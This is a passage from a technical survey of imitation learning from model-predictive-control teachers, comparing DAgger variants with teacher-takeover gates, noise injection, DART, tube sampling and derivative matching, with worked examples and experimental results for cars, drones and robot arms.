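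The experiment compared cloning with three rounds of DAgger. At each step, the teacher acted with a probability of 60% in the first round, 36% in the second and 21% in the third. Each finished network then drove three test runs of up to 60 seconds. Completion is the share of that time the car drove before crashing, and copying error is the average difference between the network's commands and the teacher's during the test.

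| Training | Samples | Average speed | Completion | Copying error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC teacher | – | 6.05 m/s | 100% | 0 |
| Cloning | 3,000 | 4.97 m/s | 100% | 0.108 |
| Cloning | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 51% | 0.108 |
| Cloning | 9,000 | 5.79 m/s | 53% | 0.123 |
| Cloning | 12,000 | 5.95 m/s | 69% | 0.105 |
| DAgger, 1 round | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 0.090 |
| DAgger, 2 rounds | 9,000 | 5.89 m/s | 100% | 0.075 |
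| DAgger, 3 rounds | 12,000 | 6.07 m/s | 100% | 0.064 |

After three rounds, the learner had four minutes of driving data and matched the speed of its much better equipped teacher. A policy cloned from the same amount of data still crashed. The learner succeeded even though Pan and colleagues stopped training runs when the car was about to crash and left those runs out of the data, which removed some of the states where corrections would have been most useful.

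The two smallest cloning experiments also show why networks with the same copying error can perform differently. Both had an error of 0.108, but one finished every run and the other drove only half the distance in time. The network that finished had the smaller steering error (0.092 against 0.162) and the larger throttle error (0.124 against 0.055). Its throttle errors made it slow, while the other network's steering errors made it hit the barrier.

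The track suited a learner with less information than its teacher. The network was trained and tested on the same circuit, and its features responded to the track's edges and to parts of a nearby building. The image therefore probably contained most of what the teacher knew about the car's position. It didn't contain the speed, and adding the wheel sensors consistently reduced the copying error.

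## Who acts during training and when the teacher is asked

Plain DAgger runs a half-trained learner on the system to find out where it drifts. In a simulator, a crash only means restarting the run, but on a real car or drone it can destroy the machine. Several variants therefore use a gating rule, which decides at each step whether the learner or the teacher acts. The variants also differ in which states the teacher labels, and so in how much of the learner's own drift ends up in the training data.

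### Acting only when the two agree

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, lets the learner $\hat\pi$ act in state $x$ only if its action is close to the teacher's:

$$\|\hat\pi(x)-\pi^\star(x)\|^2\le\tau .$$

Checking the inequality directly would require querying the teacher at every step, so SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether it holds. If the classifier predicts that it does, the learner acts and the state gets no label. Otherwise the teacher acts, and its action becomes the label for that state. SafeDAgger retrains both the learner and the classifier each round.

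In the earlier example, the plant is $y(t+1)=1.2\,y(t)+v(t)$, the teacher applies $v=-0.7y$, and the learner always outputs zero. Their actions differ by $0.7|y|$, so with $\tau=0.0049$ and a perfect classifier, the learner acts as long as $|y|\le0.1$. A disturbance of 0.01 grows by 20% per step and passes 0.1 after 13 steps. The teacher then halves it, and the learner takes over again. The state never exceeds 0.12, and a single label is enough to fit the gain of −0.7. With the limited actuator, this gate would also have prevented the long first run to large states that spoiled the fit. But the training data then contain no states beyond 0.12. A disturbance of 1 in operation would be far outside this range, where a linear learner would still be correct but a neural network might not be.

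Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator, where a network had to steer and brake from camera images. The teacher was a rule-based controller that knew the true positions of all the cars. SafeDAgger and DAgger each added 70,000 labelled images over three rounds, and SafeDAgger's learner improved much faster. After the third round it drove perfectly on the test tracks, as measured by completed laps and damage. Since both methods used the same number of labels, the result suggests that the states the classifier flagged were more informative than a random selection. At test time, a learner trained only by cloning also drove without fault when the classifier decided when the teacher should take over, which it did for 7% of the time, or 11% in traffic.

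Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's guarantee if $\tau$ grows until the learner acts everywhere. But the classifier then flags no states, so the labelling rule would produce no new data. The argument works only if the teacher also labels the states in which the learner acts.

### Adding the learner's uncertainty

A fixed margin is too strict where mistakes are harmless and too loose near danger. A learner can also agree with the teacher by chance in a state unlike any in its data. DropoutDAgger, from Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, guards against chance agreement by evaluating the network $M$ times, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off. This gives $M$ actions $\hat\pi_j(x)$, which scatter widely in unfamiliar states. The learner applies their mean if at least a share $p$ of them lie within the margin:

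$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big\{\|\hat\pi_j(x)-\pi^\star(x)\|\le\tau\big\}\ge p .$$

A year later, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, separated the two conditions. They train several networks on the same data and let the mean action $\bar\pi(x)$ through if

$$\|\bar\pi(x)-\pi^\star(x)\|^2\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2(x)\le\chi ,$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the networks' actions. They call these conditions the discrepancy rule and the doubt rule. DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger both query the teacher in every state, whoever acts, and keep all the labels.

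The DropoutDAgger experiments used a simulated running robot and a simulated car that had to leave a room using noisy distance readings. The car's teacher knew its exact position. On both tasks, the gated system performed as well during training as the teacher alone. The learner improved about as fast on the robot as it did under other variants, and on the car it did better than under any of them. But when the threshold $\tau$ was too low or the threshold $p$ too high, the learner performed only as well as behaviour cloning.

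In EnsembleDAgger's pendulum experiment, Menda and colleagues adjusted the discrepancy and doubt rules so that each let the learner act in an equally large part of the state space. The doubt rule let the learner act mostly near states that already had labels. The learner could move the pendulum to the edge of this region, where the teacher took over and supplied new labels. The discrepancy rule let the learner act in scattered places where the learner and teacher happened to agree. It rarely let the learner leave the teacher's trajectories, so the data were little better than those from behavioral cloning.

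With fixed thresholds, the doubt rule caused no failures in 30 repetitions of six rounds. A failure meant leaving the region from which the teacher could recover. Both versions of the discrepancy rule caused some failures, and the stricter version caused fewer but produced a worse learner. In a simulated running task, the doubt rule again trained a better learner for the same loss of performance during training. Requiring both conditions made training safer still, but improved the learner only slightly, at one of the settings tested.

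The doubt rule assumes that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, which is reasonable if the teacher stays away from danger. An MPC may not, since its optimal path often runs right along a constraint. The doubt rule would let the learner act in the states there because they are familiar, even though they leave almost no margin for error. Tightening the MPC's constraints, as Ahn and colleagues' robust MPC does, would restore some of that margin.

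### When the teacher is a person

A person finds it hard to steer a car that only sometimes responds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the person decide when to take over and when to hand back. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of states the person considers safe, the policy in round $i$ is

$$\pi_i(x)=g(x)\,\pi^\star(x)+\big(1-g(x)\big)\,\hat\pi_i(x),\qquad g(x)=\mathbf 1[x\notin\mathcal P],$$

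and only the states with $g(x)=1$ enter the data. The learner therefore sees how to recover, with labels from someone in full control of the car.

In simulated driving around parked cars, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the person was in control less often. Kelly and colleagues then tested it on a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They caution that these tests were too few to be statistically convincing, and that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks where a person can't spot danger quickly.

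Their experiments also suggest setting a doubt threshold by recording an ensemble's doubt whenever the person takes over and averaging the last quarter of the values. In simulation, the finished learner had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started in states below this threshold as when it started in similar states above it.

Each takeover also interrupts whatever else the person is doing. If a run has $C$ takeovers, each with $I$ actions by the person and $L$ time steps lost in switching, the burden is

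$$B=C\,(L+I).$$

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeDAgger with a stricter test for handing control back, to reduce $C$. This cut switches by about 60%, both on three simulated tasks and on a physical robot handling fabric.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, also ask whether the learner is likely to fail. They train a function $\hat q(x)$ to estimate the learner's chance of completing the task from state $x$, with earlier success counting for more, and define risk as $1-\hat q(x)$. Novelty is the variance across an ensemble. The person takes over if

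$$\text{Novelty}(x)>\kappa_1\quad\text{or}\quad\text{Risk}(x)>\kappa_2,$$

and hands back once

$$\|\hat\pi(x)-\pi^\star(x)\|^2<\kappa_3\quad\text{and}\quad\text{Risk}(x)<\kappa_4 .$$

The user chooses only a budget $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. The thresholds $\kappa_1$ for novelty and $\kappa_2$ for risk are set at the values exceeded in a share $\alpha$ of the states the learner has visited. The stricter $\kappa_4$ is the median risk, and $\kappa_3$ is the average disagreement in states the person visited. With a budget of 1%, novelty triggered a takeover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the budget.

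In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The counts below are averages per successful training episode, and the last column gives the trained learner's success rate without help.

| Method | Takeovers | Person's actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
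| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger collected far more teacher actions than the other methods, which may explain part of its lead. The risk-only version collected nearly as many and still reached only 49%, so the choice of states seems to matter too. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the teacher less than SafeDAgger only if each takeover wastes more than about 8 time steps. The threshold is 38 steps for HG-DAgger and 52 for LazyDAgger.

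Switching control slowed work in a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots. They completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with either LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. On a physical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10, and the cloned policy in none. The difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger on this task is too small to show which is better.

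### PLATO: an MPC that leans towards the learner

Instead of switching between teacher and learner, Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, let an MPC act at every step and penalise it for departing from the learner. The learner never controls the system during training, but the system still moves towards the states the learner would reach. At step $t$, the MPC looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

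$$J_t(\pi\mid x_t)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)\big).$$

$J_t$ is the expected cost from now on, and $o_t$ is what the learner observes, such as a camera image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both policies choose a mean action and add Gaussian noise. If $\mu$ is the MPC's mean action and the learner has mean $\mu_\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta$, the penalty on the mean is a weighted squared distance:

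$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\mu-\mu_\theta)^\top\Sigma_\theta^{-1}(\mu-\mu_\theta).$$

The penalty applies only to the current action, because penalising later ones would require predicting future camera images.

Each training step then works as follows:

1. The MPC solves the penalised problem and applies the resulting action.
2. From the same state, it solves the ordinary problem without the penalty. The answer becomes the label for the current observation.
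3. The system moves to its next state. After $T$ steps, the learner trains on all the data so far, and the next round begins.

The label has to come from the unmodified MPC, or the learner would partly be copying itself.

The scalar plant shows what the penalty does. Suppose an action error of $e$ adds $we^2$ to the MPC's cost, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the learner's action $\hat v$. The MPC then applies a weighted average of the two actions:

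$$v=\frac{w\,v^\star+\lambda\,\hat v}{w+\lambda}.$$

If the learner outputs zero and $\lambda=w$, the MPC applies $-0.35y$. After five steps, 44% of a deviation remains, compared with 3% under the ordinary MPC. The run therefore spends more time away from the target, while every label is still $-0.7y$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2.5w$, the state grows. With $\lambda=0$ the method is behaviour cloning, and as $\lambda$ tends to infinity it approaches DAgger with the learner always acting. The method has an advantage over a fixed mixture near an obstacle, where the collision cost outweighs the penalty and the MPC departs from the learner's action.

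Kahn and colleagues prove the bound

$$J(\pi_\theta)\le J(\pi^\star)+\delta\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;O(T)+O(1).$$

Here $\delta$ is the recoverability constant, called $u$ in earlier sections, and $\varepsilon$ limits the learner's divergence from the unmodified MPC in the training states. The proof passes from teacher to learner one step at a time, as in the recoverability bound, but then has to carry the error over from PLATO's states to the learner's own. If the penalised MPC's divergence from the learner is at most $\varepsilon_\lambda$ everywhere, the two state distributions at step $t$ differ by at most $2t\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}$. Adding up the steps gives an extra cost of at most

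$$\delta T\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\delta T(T+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}.$$

The second term grows only linearly with $T$ if $\lambda$ is large enough to make $\varepsilon_\lambda$ of order $1/T^2$. PLATO's guarantee is then of the same order as DAgger's, although PLATO never runs the learner.

That condition conflicts with safety. For $T=100$, $1/T^2$ is 0.0001. If both policies have the same noise, the MPC's mean action could differ from the learner's by only about 1.4% of a standard deviation, leaving it little room to avoid a tree. In practice, Kahn and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from zero until the flight cost began to rise, which does not guarantee that the theorem's condition is met. The proof also applies the bound on training error to states outside the training data, where a network is least reliable.

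The experiments simulated a quadrotor flying through a winding canyon at 6 m/s and a forest at 2 m/s. The MPC had access to the full state, while the learner received the quadrotor's orientation and velocities plus either 30 laser distances or a tiny camera image. For each method, Kahn and colleagues trained ten networks and flew each one 20 times after every round.

PLATO's networks took fewer rounds than those of the other methods to learn to fly longer without crashing, and their final flight times were better or comparable. Some DAgger schedules eventually did about as well, but they crashed many more times in training. PLATO averaged less than one crash per round of two minutes' flight, about the same as the unmodified MPC. The difference was clearest when training moved from the canyon to the forest halfway through. Methods that ran the learner crashed often because it had never seen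 trees, whereas PLATO still averaged less than one crash per episode. A fairly broad range of $\lambda$ worked. All of these flights were simulated.

### Certified DAgger: only provably stable learners may act

Vu and colleagues (September 2026) let the learner act alone only if it passes a stability test. The test looks for a Lyapunov function $V(x)=x^\top Px$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If $V$ falls at every step, the system must settle at the target.

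With a linear vehicle model, the network's activation functions are the only nonlinear part of the loop. Each has a slope between 0 and 1, so after a shift that makes zero input give zero output, its input $v$ and output $w$ satisfy $w(v-w)\ge0$. Vu and colleagues combine these inequalities with the vehicle model into a matrix $\mathcal M(P,\Lambda,\theta)$, where $\Lambda$ holds a positive weight for each inequality and $\theta$ the network's weights. If every eigenvalue of $\mathcal M$ is negative, $V$ is certain to fall. The certificate margin is the distance of the largest eigenvalue below zero:

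$$m=-\lambda_{\max}\big(\mathcal M(P,\Lambda,\theta)\big)>0 .$$

During training, a barrier term $-\log m$ in the loss grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. If an update loses the certificate anyway, a projection finds the closest weights that have one:

$$\min_{\theta',P,\Lambda}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\succ0,\;\Lambda\succ0,\;\mathcal M(P,\Lambda,\theta')\prec0 .$$

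For the scalar plant with $V=y^2$, a learner $v=ky$ has a margin of $1-(1.2+k)^2$, which is 0.75 at the teacher's gain of −0.7 and about 0.1 at a gain of −0.25. A learner with $k=0$ has a margin of −0.44, so it is not allowed to run. Projection would move its gain to just below −0.2, where the run is stable but deviations shrink very slowly. The plant then stays away from the target for a long time, and the MPC labels every state it visits.

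The experiments used the small vehicle described earlier and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. DAgger reduced the lateral error under every training loss, but the other measurements were more mixed. Each cell gives the values without and with DAgger, in that order.

| Training loss | Heading error (rad) | Steering change per step | Certificate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.261 / 0.271 | 0.61° / 1.06° | 0.021 / 0.025 |
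| Q-gap | 0.261 / 0.272 | 0.81° / 1.40° | 0.028 / 0.031 |
| Combination | 0.268 / 0.254 | 7.67° / 2.00° | 0.032 / 0.036 |

Heading errors rose slightly for two of the three losses. All six networks passed the test, including the one cloned on squared error without a barrier, so these results don't show the certificate keeping a dangerous policy off the track. The MPC was also on standby during data collection and took over when the vehicle met preset conditions, so it is hard to credit safe runs to the certificate.

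The proof assumes the linear model is exact and covers only a network that receives the model's four error variables. The network on the vehicle has eight inputs, including the path's curvature and the previous steering command, so the proof does not obviously apply to it. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, since a stable vehicle can leave its lane before it returns to the path.

### Safe runs and unlabelled drift

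A gate that gives the teacher control early keeps the system near the states the teacher visits, where the learner needs the least help. How much this harms training depends partly on whether the teacher also labels the steps the learner takes.

| Method | Who acts | Labels for the learner's own steps |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Learner, unless a classifier predicts disagreement | No |
| DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger | Learner, if close to the teacher and confident | Yes |
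| HG-DAgger | Learner, until a person takes over | No |
| ThriftyDAgger | Learner, until novelty or risk is high | No |
| PLATO | Penalised MPC | The learner never acts |
| Certified DAgger | Certified learner, with the MPC as a backup | Yes |

HG-DAgger discards the moments just before a takeover, when a small correction might have made the takeover unnecessary. During a long intervention, the person may also drive through states the learner would never reach. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026), letting people choose when to hand back control gives better labels, but in states less like the learner's own.

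When the teacher is a person, there are good reasons to accept that drawback. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* that people are poor at specifying continuous commands and can't do it at the speed of a control loop. An MPC, however, gives the same label whether or not it is in control, and it loses no time in switching. For an MPC, the burden $C(L+I)$ reduces to the number of solves, and ThriftyDAgger required the most solves of any method in the peg test.

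An MPC can also label recorded states after the run, so which states get labels need not depend on who acts. In a simulator, the learner can act alone, with a gate only to stop a poor early learner from wasting the run. Labelling only selected states still saves computing time. In Zhang and Cho's experiment, DAgger recorded up to 390,000 states per round. At the pendulum MPC's average of 114 ms per solve, labelling them all would take about 12 hours on one processor, compared with 57 minutes for the 30,000 used in each of the first two rounds.

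On real hardware, a slow MPC can rule out some of these methods. DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger need the teacher's action before they can let the learner act, and PLATO needs two MPC solutions per step, one of them before the system can move. The pendulum's MPC takes on average almost four times the 30 ms control interval, so it would be too slow for all three. A classifier or a doubt threshold could signal in time that the learner should not act, but a simpler backup controller would have to take over, and the MPC would label the recorded states later.

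## Covering the drift in advance by perturbing the teacher's data

DAgger runs the learner to find the states it drifts into. An engineer can also produce such states beforehand by pushing the system off course while the teacher controls it, then record how the teacher recovers. The learner then never controls the system during training. The engineer can collect all the data in one round and spread the runs over many processors, since no run has to wait for a newly trained network.

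The data only have to cover a band around the teacher's path. Suppose the teacher's closed loop is incrementally stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and the learner's action is wrong by at most

$$\frac{1-\rho}{C}\,\varepsilon$$

wherever the state is within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's path. The teacher's loop amplifies such errors by at most $C/(1-\rho)$, so they can't push the state further than $\varepsilon$ from the path. Zhang and colleagues use a refined version of this argument in their 2025 analysis of noise injection.

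The scalar plant $y(t+1)=1.2\,y(t)+v(t)$ with the teacher $v=-0.7y$ has $C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, so the error may be at most $0.5\varepsilon$. The learner $v=-0.5y+0.01$ has an error of at most $0.2\varepsilon+0.01$ inside the band, so it meets the condition from $\varepsilon=0.033$ upwards. The state settles at 0.033. A learner that always outputs zero has an error of $0.7\varepsilon$ at the edge of the band, so it fails the condition for every $\varepsilon$.

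### Noisy commands, clean labels

Noise injection is the simplest way to collect data in the band of states around the teacher's trajectory. At each step, the MPC computes an action, the simulator applies that action plus random noise, and the dataset records the action without the noise. The MPC then solves again from the disturbed state, and the resulting action labels a state the undisturbed run would have missed. Each step takes one solve, as in an ordinary demonstration.

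With noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the scalar plant moves around within 0.2 of the target instead of staying at zero. As in the DAgger example, the labels then determine the gain exactly. If the dataset recorded the noisy actions instead, the gain would have a standard error of about $0.87/\sqrt n$ after $n$ steps, which is 0.087 after 100 steps. Stronger noise would not reduce this error, because it spreads the labels as much as it spreads the states.

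DART, which Laskey, Lee and colleagues introduced in 2017, shapes the noise to resemble the learner's own mistakes. The aim is for the disturbed teacher to visit the same states the learner would. Let $e_t=\pi_\theta(x_t)-\pi^\star(x_t)$ be the learner's error in a state the disturbed teacher has reached. In the form that Wang and Kantor give, the noise covariance for the next round is

$$\Sigma=\frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e_te_t^\top .$$

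The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ sets the shape of the noise. If the learner's mean squared error is 0.09 in steering and 0.01 in throttle, 90% of the noise variance goes into steering. $\alpha$ sets the size of the noise and represents the total squared error the designer expects from the finished learner over a run. DART evaluates the learner on recorded states but never executes its actions.

The designer has to guess $\alpha$ before the learner is finished, and Wang and Kantor point out that a poor guess means repeating the data collection. They instead estimate the noise from the learner, a diffusion policy. This is a network that generates actions by gradually removing random noise, so it can produce many different actions for one observation. They take the shape of the noise to add from the spread of those actions along a recorded path, and its size from simulated runs in which the learner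 is pulled gently towards the path. In simulated tasks where a robot arm reaches through a narrow space, this matched the best noise level found by trying several. The method is a hybrid, however, because the recorded paths are corrections from an expert who takes over while the learner is running.

### When one round of noisy data is enough

The exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues apply to learners trained on the teacher's undisturbed runs, so they no longer apply when noise changes the data. For example, their two plants look identical in the undisturbed demonstrations, but if noise moves the state to $(0.1, z)$, the first entry of the label is $-0.14-0.6z$ for plant 1 and $0.09-0.6z$ for plant 2, and the learner can tell them apart.

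Zhang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They measure the trajectory error, which adds up the squared distances between the learner's and the teacher's states and actions, with each step capped at 1. Half of the training runs are clean and half have noise of size $\sigma$. If $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the learner's total squared action error on such data, then

$$J_{\text{traj}}\le c\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,J_{\text{demo}},$$

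where $c$ depends on the problem but not on $T$. The plant may be unstable on its own. The proof combines three observations:

1. The learner's mistakes enter the system through its actions, so at first they can only push the state in directions that actions can reach. Nonlinear effects push it in other directions too, but these are of second order in the size of the deviation.
2. Noise on the actions pushes the state in the same directions. It spreads the data most where the closed loop amplifies disturbances most. Directions it barely reaches matter little, because the learner's errors barely grow there either.
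3. A smooth learner that fits both the clean and the noisy runs must match the teacher's slope in the directions that the noise has excited. It then meets the condition for staying inside the band.

The clean runs are necessary because noise in a nonlinear system shifts the average path. Zhang and colleagues construct two teachers that can be told apart from a single clean run, but almost never from noisy runs when there are many inputs. A learner trained only on noisy runs therefore keeps an error of order $\sigma^4$, however much data it has. Mixing in clean runs removes this error, so the engineer can use fairly strong noise, up to a limit that depends on the curvature of the teacher and the plant.

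The theorem requires the teacher's loop to be incrementally stable, and the teacher, the learner and the dynamics to be smooth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MPC may not satisfy the smoothness assumption, but they expect the result to extend to piecewise smooth policies. That seems plausible for a linear MPC, whose policy has kinks but no jumps. It is less likely for a time-optimal controller like the Furuta pendulum's, because no smooth network can copy its jumps, however the engineer collects the data.

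Zhang and colleagues' experiments used simulated robots with trained neural networks as teachers, which fit the smoothness assumption better than an MPC would. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with six actuators, strong enough noise performed about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, a human figure, plain noise was more reliable than either. They attribute DAgger's trouble to poor runs by the early learners, and DART's to concentrating its noise too aggressively in a few directions.

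The HalfCheetah experiments also confirmed two details of the analysis. With noise of about 0.4 on actions that range from −1 to 1, training on the noisy actions ruined the learner's performance, while training on the clean actions improved it. The proportion of clean runs mattered little once there were enough noisy runs.

### Sampling states from a robust controller's tube

With noise injection, the states the system reaches depend on chance. A robust MPC already describes the states the system might reach. Given a bound on the disturbances, it keeps the system inside a tube, a region of fixed shape that moves with the planned path. For the scalar plant with disturbances of up to 0.1, the tube extends $0.1/(1-0.5)=0.2$ on either side of the plan.

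Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation*, use the tube to create training data for a small multirotor aircraft. With a linear model, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a bound on the disturbances expected in operation (here a force of up to 35% of the aircraft's weight) and estimate the tube by simulation. They approximate it by a box.
2. Run the robust MPC once without disturbances, and record its planned state $\bar x_t$ and planned action $\bar u_t$ at every step.
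3. At each step, pick extra states $x^+$ on the surface of the box around $\bar x_t$. With eight state variables, the box has 16 faces and 256 corners. The sparse version uses the centres of the faces and the dense version uses the corners.
4. Label each extra state with $u^+=\bar u_t+K(x^+-\bar x_t)$ and train the network on all the data.

The formula in step 4 is the feedback rule of Ahn and colleagues' robust MPC. It needs only a matrix multiplication, so in the sparse version a 70-step run yields 1,120 extra labels without solving the MPC problem again. An MPC that solved again from $x^+$ might choose a different plan and a slightly different action, but the labeled action still keeps the system inside the tube.

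In the first simulated test, the aircraft flew a figure of eight for seven seconds under a wind-like force of 25–30% of its weight. The table gives the share of test flights that stayed within the state limits once each method had converged. Training took place in calm air, except in the rows with random disturbances.

| Extra training data | Cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.6% |
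| States from a region 5% as wide as the tube | 53.5% | 83.3% |
| Random disturbances during training | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 16 states per step from the whole tube | 99.9% | 100% |

With tube sampling, one demonstration was enough for full success. With random disturbances (domain randomisation), cloning first reached full success after 15 demonstrations and DAgger after 20. The poor results with the narrow region show that the extra states have to lie about as far out as the wind can push the aircraft. The dense version did no better than the sparse one here, but took 114 seconds to train instead of 3.8.

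Tube sampling can also help with modest plant mismatch, because the robust MPC treats model error as another disturbance. When Tagliabue and How changed the aircraft's drag coefficients, one demonstration was again enough, compared with 9 for plain DAgger and 18 for plain cloning.

### A flip from one demonstration

The second task was a full flip in nearly minimum time, which requires a nonlinear model. The controller that keeps the aircraft in its tube is then a second MPC, so each exact label would require another solve. Tagliabue and How instead compute the sensitivity of the solution,

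$$K_t=\frac{\partial u_0^\star}{\partial x}(x_t),$$

which describes how the first action would change with the starting state. The extra label is $u^+=u_t+K_t(x^+-x_t)$. Computing $K_t$ takes about 2.3 ms, a third of the time for a full solve, and the same matrix serves every extra state at that step. The label's error grows with the square of the distance from $x_t$, provided the same constraints stay active.

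With these labels, the learner completed every simulated flip after one demonstration, with or without wind. DAgger with domain randomisation needed about 60 demonstrations for full success in calm air and more than 100 in wind. The cost gap in the table below is the difference between the learner's tracking cost and the teacher's, as a percentage of the teacher's. The two tube and neighbourhood methods also used DAgger for any demonstrations after the first.

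| Method | Demonstrations | Success, calm / wind | Cost gap, calm / wind | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation with DAgger | 100 | 100% / 97% | 634% / 1,277% | 810 s |
| Domain randomisation with DAgger | 200 | 100% / 99% | 91% / 274% | 1,970 s |
| Narrow neighbourhood, 100 states per step | 1 | 100% / 87% | 12% / 562% | 409 s |
| Tube, 25 states per step | 1 | 100% / 100% | 579% / 160% | 92 s |
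| Tube, 25 states per step | 10 | 100% / 100% | 110% / 100% | 124 s |

"Success" means only that the aircraft stayed within its state limits. After one demonstration, the tube-trained learner's tracking cost in calm air was nearly seven times the teacher's. Sampling close to the path made the flip much more accurate in calm air but less reliable in wind. Tagliabue and How reduce the gap by discarding the approximate labels after the first round of training and continuing with a few exact demonstrations. After ten demonstrations, the cost was still about twice the teacher's.

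The comparison also puts DAgger at a disadvantage because Tagliabue and How, to save time, updated each network only on the newest batch of demonstrations, whereas DAgger normally retrains on everything collected so far. They mention forgetting as a possible reason why the cloned networks failed. It may have slowed DAgger too, so a factor of 60 or 100 probably overstates the advantage of tube sampling over DAgger with full retraining.

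The saving matters more when the MPC is slow. One demonstration of the flip takes 150 solves at about 7 ms each, so 100 demonstrations take less than two minutes of solving. At 114 ms per solve, the speed of the Furuta pendulum's MPC, one demonstration would take 17 seconds and 100 would take 28 minutes.

The results held on the real aircraft. A network trained on two simulated demonstrations, in about 100 seconds in total, completed five flips in a row. It also completed three with a hanging load and three with a drag plate, although Tagliabue and How first raised the gains of the separate attitude controller. In another test, a network trained on a single demonstration flew a circle close to its position limits. With a hanging load and wind, the robust MPC and the network that imitated it stayed within those limits, but an ordinary MPC did not.

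The method depends on a realistic disturbance bound, and Tagliabue and How leave a formal certificate for the trained network to future work. Their later *Tube-NeRF* extends tube sampling to learners that fly using camera images. It uses a neural model of the scene to render what the camera would see from each sampled state.

### Matching the teacher's derivatives

Taylor series imitation learning, which Pfrommer and colleagues proposed in 2022, gets the same information without visiting any extra states. Near a recorded state $x$, the teacher's policy has the expansion

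$$\pi^\star(x+\delta)=\pi^\star(x)+\frac{\partial\pi^\star}{\partial x}(x)\,\delta+\dots$$

Behaviour cloning matches only the first term. Taylor series imitation learning also penalises differences in the derivatives, up to a chosen order. When it uses only first derivatives, it is essentially the Sobolev training described earlier.

Matching the teacher's first derivatives is enough when the teacher's loop is exponentially stable. The learner's error at a small distance $\delta$ from the path is roughly its error on the path plus $\delta$ times its slope error. In the scalar example, a slope error below 0.5 is enough to keep the learner in a band. For other teachers, the learner must also match higher derivatives. If the plant is $y(t+1)=y(t)+v(t)$ and the teacher applies $v=-y^3$, the teacher's first and second derivatives at zero are both zero. A learner that matched only those could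 output zero everywhere and never correct a deviation.

Sampling nearby states has almost the same effect as matching first derivatives. Suppose the learner has an error of $e_0$ at a recorded state and a slope error of $e_1$, and the samples around that state have an average deviation of zero and a variance of $s^2$. The average squared error on the samples is then

$$\mathbb E\big[(e_0+e_1\delta)^2\big]=e_0^2+s^2e_1^2 .$$

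This is the Sobolev loss with weight $\alpha=s^2$. Noise injection and tube sampling both train the slope this way, and the size of the noise or tube sets the weight $\alpha$.

Zhang and colleagues consider access to the teacher's derivatives a very strong requirement. It would be for a human driver, but an MPC solver can calculate them. Krishnamoorthy used these derivatives in 2022 to generate extra labels throughout the feasible set, and in 2023 combined this method with DAgger to concentrate on relevant states. According to Tagliabue and How, this work was tested only on simulated systems with two state variables.

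Derivative-based labels become unreliable where the active constraints change. If the scalar plant's actuator is limited to actions between −1 and 1, the teacher's action at $y=1.2$ is −0.84 and its slope is −0.7. Extending that line to $y=2$ gives a label of −1.4, but the teacher would apply −1. Noise injection avoids this error because the MPC solves the full optimization problem in every state the noise produces. For larger deviations, Tagliabue and How describe an intermediate option that solves one quadratic program per sample and allows the active constraints to change.

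### Playing several actions without feedback

Action chunking changes how the learner acts instead of what it trains on. From the current state, the network outputs the next $\ell$ actions, and the system carries them all out before the network receives a new state. This differs from an MPC, which normally discards all but the first action of its plan, but it can stop a bad learner from destabilising a stable plant.

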